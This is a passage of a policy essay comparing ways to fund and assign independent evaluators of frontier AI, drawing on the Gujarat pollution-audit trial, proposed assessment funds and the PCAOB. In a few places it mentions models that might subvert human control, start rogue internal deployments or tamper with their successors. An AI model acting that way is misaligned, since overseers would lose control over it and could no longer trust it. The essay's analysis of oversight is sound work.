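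After release, a developer that signs the code must give an "adequate" number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. Evaluators must also get access to its chain of thought and to a version with as few safeguards as possible, if one exists. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. The developer must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms resemble the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer.

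The code does not fund the evaluators' salaries, so a university team that gets free access still has to pay its own staff, as does a researcher who obtains TikTok data under the Digital Services Act. The code also does not set an adequate number of evaluators, and the developer writes the criteria for selecting them. A developer could therefore choose a few sympathetic groups, although it must publish its criteria, which outsiders could then criticize.

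### State laws in the US

California and New York were the first US states to pass laws on the safety of frontier models. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar disclosure-based approach.

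California's law does not require anyone to pay for an audit. A developer that hires an evaluator will normally pay for it, but the developer decides whether to hire one, whom to choose and how much to show them. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that outsiders played little part. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to pay for an independent audit every year.

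Disclosure still has some effect, because customers and insurers can compare what developers report and ask why one used no outside evaluators. But readers learn little from a statement that an evaluator was involved unless the developer also discloses what access the evaluator had and what was redacted.

### How much of this concerns products in use?

OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". METR's alignment assessment of OpenAI examines the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Goodfire will also look at training. Apollo will assess four claims, including one about training and one that models have not tried to subvert human control during internal use. Checking the claim about internal use counts as a check after deployment under the US government's definition.

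Transluce will examine at least one newer model that only OpenAI uses, but it can publish results only for models OpenAI has released. OpenAI's board committee will also learn what Transluce finds about the unreleased model.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives good reasons for evaluating models before release. It argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Long before customers can use a model, it might also start a rogue deployment inside the company or tamper with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with only the finished model cannot see.

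But a customer such as a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot gives its patients sound advice, which an embedded evaluator looking for sabotage in a training run will not find out. Customers also often use a model through an agent, which combines it with other software. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that this software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and that assessing a complete agent remains expensive. The AI company's own evaluators could test its standard products, but not most of its customers' versions.

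Accenture may come closest to this kind of work. Anthropic expects it to contribute its knowledge of how businesses use AI, and its clients include many of the deployers whose records an external validation would need. But Accenture would need their permission to use those records, and any client unhappy with Claude would have to report the problem to a firm that may have helped install it.

### The case for letting the company pay

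The developer profits from the model, so charging the developer is arguably fairer than charging taxpayers or donors. The developer also has the strongest reason to act quickly, especially when rivals are making similar promises. METR's staff were inside Anthropic about a month after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised employee-like access. By contrast, a European regulator took almost four months to reject a team's application for TikTok's data.

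A developer can also afford many more evaluators than donors have funded so far. If finding faults in a frontier model takes hundreds of specialists, the developer could hire them with $200 million a year.

The argument about access is weaker. Outsiders need the company's cooperation to see training records, but METR and Transluce got inside access without accepting a fee. Developers also provide computing and desks, which are cheap for them and expensive for a non-profit. A developer can therefore give evaluators access without paying their salaries, and a fee mainly adds money for staff.

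### The case against

A company that picks its own evaluators can avoid the most critical ones. OpenAI chose four organisations that even Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, calls good picks. But it must also approve each person Transluce sends, and Transluce says OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could use any of these sensible grounds to keep out an evaluator it finds inconvenient.

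Paid evaluators have more to lose from candour than unpaid ones because they depend on repeat business. An unpaid group that loses access to one company can keep its staff and study another, but a firm that has hired 100 people for one client's contract may have to dismiss them if the client leaves. Even a company that wants honest results may come to favour evaluators it finds easy to work with. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down, but an evaluator that a client might buy has a lot to gain from staying on good terms with that client. OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could limit some of these problems.

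AI companies' control over the evidence is a problem no matter who pays the evaluator. Anthropic's redactions removed evidence from METR's report even though METR took no fee, and Accenture's evaluators will also depend on Anthropic's documents. In December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the scope of its four-month pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Because Apollo had kept the right to describe its working conditions, the public learned of the limits at the start of the pilot, months before any report was due.

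## Pooled funds and assigned auditors

Anthropic has said the money for outside evaluation should come from pooled or government sources. In a pooled fund, many payers contribute, and a body that none of them controls chooses and pays the auditors. Frontier AI has no such fund yet, but economists have tested a similar arrangement on factories in India.

### A trial with polluting factories

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required a yearly pollution audit of many of its dirtier factories. The state's High Court ordered the audits after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who reported to the plant and to the state regulator.

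An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees ($800) at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

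1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Fixed pay from a central pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees ($900) per audit, whatever the result. The money came from funds the researchers had raised, not from the plant.
3. **Repeat measurements.** Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
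4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare both groups' audits with independent readings.

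| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants with assigned auditors |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the college | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants had airborne particle levels just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, where a reading would attract little attention. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

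Duflo and colleagues found that the 15 audit firms working in both groups in the second year reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The difference was therefore not simply a result of more honest firms replacing less honest ones.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below the comparison group's. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network that helped run the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

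Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly differed, at 60% with assigned auditors and 57% without, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It issued a closure warning or cut a plant's power over 70% of the time when readings were more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over. Honest audits changed what plants did when a penalty was likely, and New York's hiring law sets no penalty for a bad ratio.

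### Did it matter who paid?

The trial can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors weren't assigned, they would still win clients by being known as lenient. An assigned auditor whose measurements weren't repeated could keep the higher fee, skip the work and take a bribe as well.

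Accuracy pay and rechecks may each have had an effect. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that assigned auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants in the old system after a college unexpectedly rechecked one of their readings there.

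Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants pay a fixed price. As of 2019, however, the regulator's own staff were still reviewing the reports instead of sending anyone to remeasure pollution. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, could be holding back remeasurement. The trial never tested this combination, in which the plants pay and nobody repeats the measurements. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the reform but kept their own rules.

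An AI fund might be tempted to make the same saving, since repeating auditors' work costs much more than assigning them by software. Repeating an audit is also harder for AI. A college can sample the same chimney ten days later with the same method and compare the result with a legal limit, but an AI developer may have updated its system by then, and often no limit exists. Even two honest teams may disagree, since a different cut-off time was enough to change the conclusion about Epic's first sepsis model.

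Paying for accuracy could then reward auditors for guessing which method the second team will use. A fund could reduce this problem by having both teams test the same saved copy of the system and agree on the method beforehand. This should be easiest for tasks with a clear right answer, such as matching faces. Repeating a fifth of the work would add roughly 20% to a fund's testing costs.

### The AI Assessment Fund

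Koivula and Tlaie, who wrote about Germany's boiler inspectors, propose an AI Assessment Fund for general-purpose AI. It would work as follows:

1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, brings together the founding members and provides the first money.
2. Each company contributes 0.05% of its capital spending on developing general-purpose AI. Donors can add to the fund.
3. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with input from industry and civil society.
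4. The fund sets minimum qualifications for assessors, such as experience in testing models and good security, and lists approved methods.
5. The fund chooses the assessors and pays them. Assessors who work with a single company have to move on after a set period.
6. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

Koivula and Tlaie estimate that one large company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which is 0.05% of capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The estimate seems to use companies' total capital spending, but the proposed charge covers only the part spent on general-purpose AI. If that part were half of the total, the contribution would be half as large.

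The rate raises $50 million for every $100 billion spent on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $200 billion in 2026 would owe $100 million. The table uses illustrative totals for all contributors and assumes, as before, that a researcher costs $500,000 a year.

| Combined AI capital spending | Yearly income of the fund | Researchers it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | 100 |
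| $300 billion | $150 million | 300 |
| $600 billion | $300 million | 600 |

These would be large sums for outside evaluation, though perhaps not for the companies. Anthropic's investment in embedded evaluation would average $200 million a year, which equals the contribution on $400 billion of capital spending.

Basing the charge on capital spending would favour developers that rent computing power. A company that builds its own data centres has high capital spending, but a developer that rents usually records the rent as an operating expense. It could therefore owe very little even if its models were the most capable on the market. A charge on total computing costs would be fairer, provided that the fund did not bill both the owner and the tenant for the same data centre.

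### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo published in September, would give the government a larger role. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would:

1. oversee the firms that audit AI systems;
2. accredit auditors that meet minimum standards;
3. collect a fee from the AI companies that opt in, to finance accredited auditors, including new ones;
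4. assign an auditor to each audit.

The fourth step resembles the Gujarat trial, although the clearinghouse might not assign auditors at random. As in the earlier invented example, assigned auditors would lose much less by being candid.

The memo mainly argues for independent testing before deployment. The clearinghouse could also send auditors back after release, but a one-off fee for each new model might not cover those visits.

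The Federation of American Scientists prefers supervised private auditors to a government testing agency partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions, which it says have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise. But the clearinghouse would be federal too, so a president who could pressure an agency could presumably pressure the people who assign the auditors.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a more market-based alternative, in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to verify that AI companies meet them. Companies that opt in get a trusted mark and clearer legal obligations. If companies can also choose their verifier, the licensed organisations will have a reason to be lenient, and the government will have to catch this when it renews licences.

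### The board that audits the auditors

US accounting has a levy, but it funds the auditors' regulator rather than the auditors. Congress created that regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron collapsed and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had overlooked signs of fraud while also earning millions from the company in consulting fees.

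The board is a private non-profit corporation. It sets standards for audits of listed companies, inspects auditors' work and punishes auditors who fall short. All listed companies pay a compulsory fee to support it, but each company still pays its own auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not include this in the Act.

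Inspections make it more likely that someone will discover a false report, and the Act's limits on consulting reduce what an auditor can earn from a client. But a client can still drop its auditor after an unfavorable report.

| Arrangement | Who pays the auditor | Who chooses the auditor | Who checks the auditor's work | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | The researchers' pool | The researchers, at random | Engineering colleges, by remeasuring | Yes |
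| Gujarat since 2015 | The plant, at a fixed price | Software, at random | The regulator, on paper (as of 2019) | Yes |
| AI Assessment Fund | The fund | The fund | A second reviewer, in outline | No |
| Federal clearinghouse | Companies, through an opt-in fee | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | No |
| US company accounts | The audited company | The audited company | The PCAOB | Yes |

NTIA, the federal agency that studied AI accountability, calls the accounting system's structure "relatively effective in providing assurance about audited financials" and lists a similar board for AI among the ideas it received. Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting’s Big Lie*, however, argues that the system still rewards auditors for pleasing their clients. One reform it considers is to let a regulator, a stock exchange or an insurer assign auditors.

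Even a compulsory levy doesn't protect an overseer from politics, and an AI clearinghouse could expect treatment similar to the audit board's. The SEC has to approve the board's budget, and in January 2026 it approved a smaller one, along with a lower fee, according to Accounting Today. Despite the SEC's role, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the power to tax listed companies gives the board a virtually unlimited budget with little oversight. A 2025 budget bill would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC without the funding requirements, as MIAG (2025), a group that speaks for investors, objected. The board survived, but the Trump administration gave it new leadership in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) describes the search for new priorities that followed.

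### Would the companies join?

Both the AI Assessment Fund and the clearinghouse depend on companies volunteering, so a developer with something to hide could stay out without risking a penalty. Participation was incomplete even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory and a plant that skipped one risked closure. Plants in the trial submitted only about 70% of the reports they seemed to owe. Some claimed the rule didn't apply to them, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that the plants that stayed away in the comparison group were especially dirty.

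The six companies that signed the White House accord can also keep their promise to hire external auditors without joining a fund, which leaves them in control.

Joining would have to give a company something that hiring its own auditor does not. Developers volunteer for the government's face recognition tests because buyers ask for the results. Governments could create similar demand for AI audits by buying only from companies that accept an assigned auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audit requirements in public purchasing, although they don't link this to assigned auditors. Insurers could offer better terms to companies that join. Fathom's plan relies partly on offering companies legal clarity, which could attract many of them but might leave injured people with a weaker case in court. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the advocacy group Center for Democracy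 and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Who controls the fund?

When a fund chooses the auditor, a company that wants a more lenient one has to put pressure on the fund. Suppose a fund collects $150 million a year, including $50 million from one company. If that company threatens to leave after a harsh report, the fund risks losing a third of its income, and its managers may pick a more lenient auditor next time. The threat would be weaker if companies committed their contributions several years ahead, and weaker still if the contributions were compulsory, like the European Union's supervisory fee.

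As founders, the Frontier Model Forum's members would supply the initial money and could also shape the rules before the first assessment began, including the list of approved methods. If that list covered cyberattacks and biological weapons but not unfair treatment of job applicants, even independent assessors would not look for unfair treatment.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors. If rival AI companies decide together whom to hire for evaluations and what to pay, they are acting as a single buyer. At present, an assessor that loses one company's business can go to another, but one that a common fund rejected might have no customers left. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent non-profit would help with the legal problem. A non-profit would help rejected assessors only if the fund also published its reasons and heard appeals. A clearinghouse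 created by Congress would have a firmer legal basis, but auditors that failed to get accredited could still be left without customers.

### Too few people to assign

In Gujarat, more qualified auditors wanted to join the trial than the researchers had plants for. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff. If six developers each needed four kinds of assessment, with a team of ten for each, the work would take 240 people, which could be most of the field.

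Random assignment achieves little if only two groups can test for a particular danger, since the developer will know roughly whom to expect. Requiring assessors to rotate would soon bring the same groups back. Each rotation would also lose what the previous team had learned, and a new team has to learn how a company works before it can find much. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields.

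Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois's AI safety law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues expect that enough people could move over from related fields to cover the lower levels of assurance, but not the highest. They also suggest that organisations with different skills form consortia, which a fund could hire as a single team.

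More money should eventually attract more people, but at first a fund with $300 million a year would probably recruit from METR, the UK institute and the AI companies. People from the companies would bring the conflicts of interest that METR already faces. The fund would have to keep them off audits of their former employers for a while, which would further shrink the pool of available auditors.

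### Money does not buy access

An auditor in Gujarat could test a plant's smoke and wastewater without seeing its trade secrets, but an AI assessor often needs internal records that only the developer can provide. Even if a fund had paid METR's salaries, Anthropic could still have redacted METR's report.

Assessors with secure pay would still face the pressure Brundage and colleagues describe to avoid findings that might lose them access to the next model. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis, which would let assessors study a model with less risk of leaking it. These could address a company's genuine worries about theft, but the company could still be reluctant to give access because the findings might embarrass it.

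A fund could require members to give access to their records, on terms written down before anyone knows the results, and could publish every refusal. But its strongest sanction would be expulsion, which a company that regretted joining might welcome. Only a law could force the company to open its records.

For a system in use, much of the evidence belongs to the deployer. Contributions from AI developers don't give an assessor the right to a hospital's patient records, but they could pay the hospital to prepare the records. In the earlier invented example, a validation covering 200 hospitals cost $2.14 million, so a $50 million contribution would pay for 23 such validations. If local costs were close to Stanford's proportions, it would pay for only two. Neither AI proposal sets money aside for this work, and the AI Assessment Fund would cover only general-purpose AI, so a specialised sepsis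 model would not qualify.

### Why Brundage and colleagues recommend no payment model

Brundage and colleagues consider several alternatives to donations and payment by AI companies:

- insurers pay the auditors;
- a regulator runs a pool of money;
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated fields pay;
- the whole industry pays a levy, which an industry body or an independent one manages;
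- some of these sources share the cost.

They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because both have more reason than the developer to want an accurate result. They expect that even a small levy could expand the field substantially. But they call for research before recommending any of the models, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work and the best choice for frontier AI is unclear.

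They are firmer about supervision, and want a body like the PCAOB that can take away an auditor's accreditation. They also ask companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public studies of audit quality. Such studies could provide some of the checking that the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, whoever pays the auditors.

Their caution about payment is reasonable, since the best evidence is one trial, in another industry, that changed several things at once. But while researchers look for the ideal payment model, AI companies are signing contracts with evaluators they chose themselves, and those contracts may be hard to replace later.

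There are too few frontier developers for a trial like Gujarat's, but there are enough hospitals. A fund could assign validators to 473 of the hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model, matching the number of plants in the Gujarat trial, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the validations. For half of the hospitals, chosen at random, Epic would pay the validator a fixed fee directly. For the rest, the fund would pay the same fee. Any difference in accuracy between the two groups would come from who paid. At $11,500 per audit, which is what one cost at Stanford, the trial would cost about $6.5 million, including the repeats.
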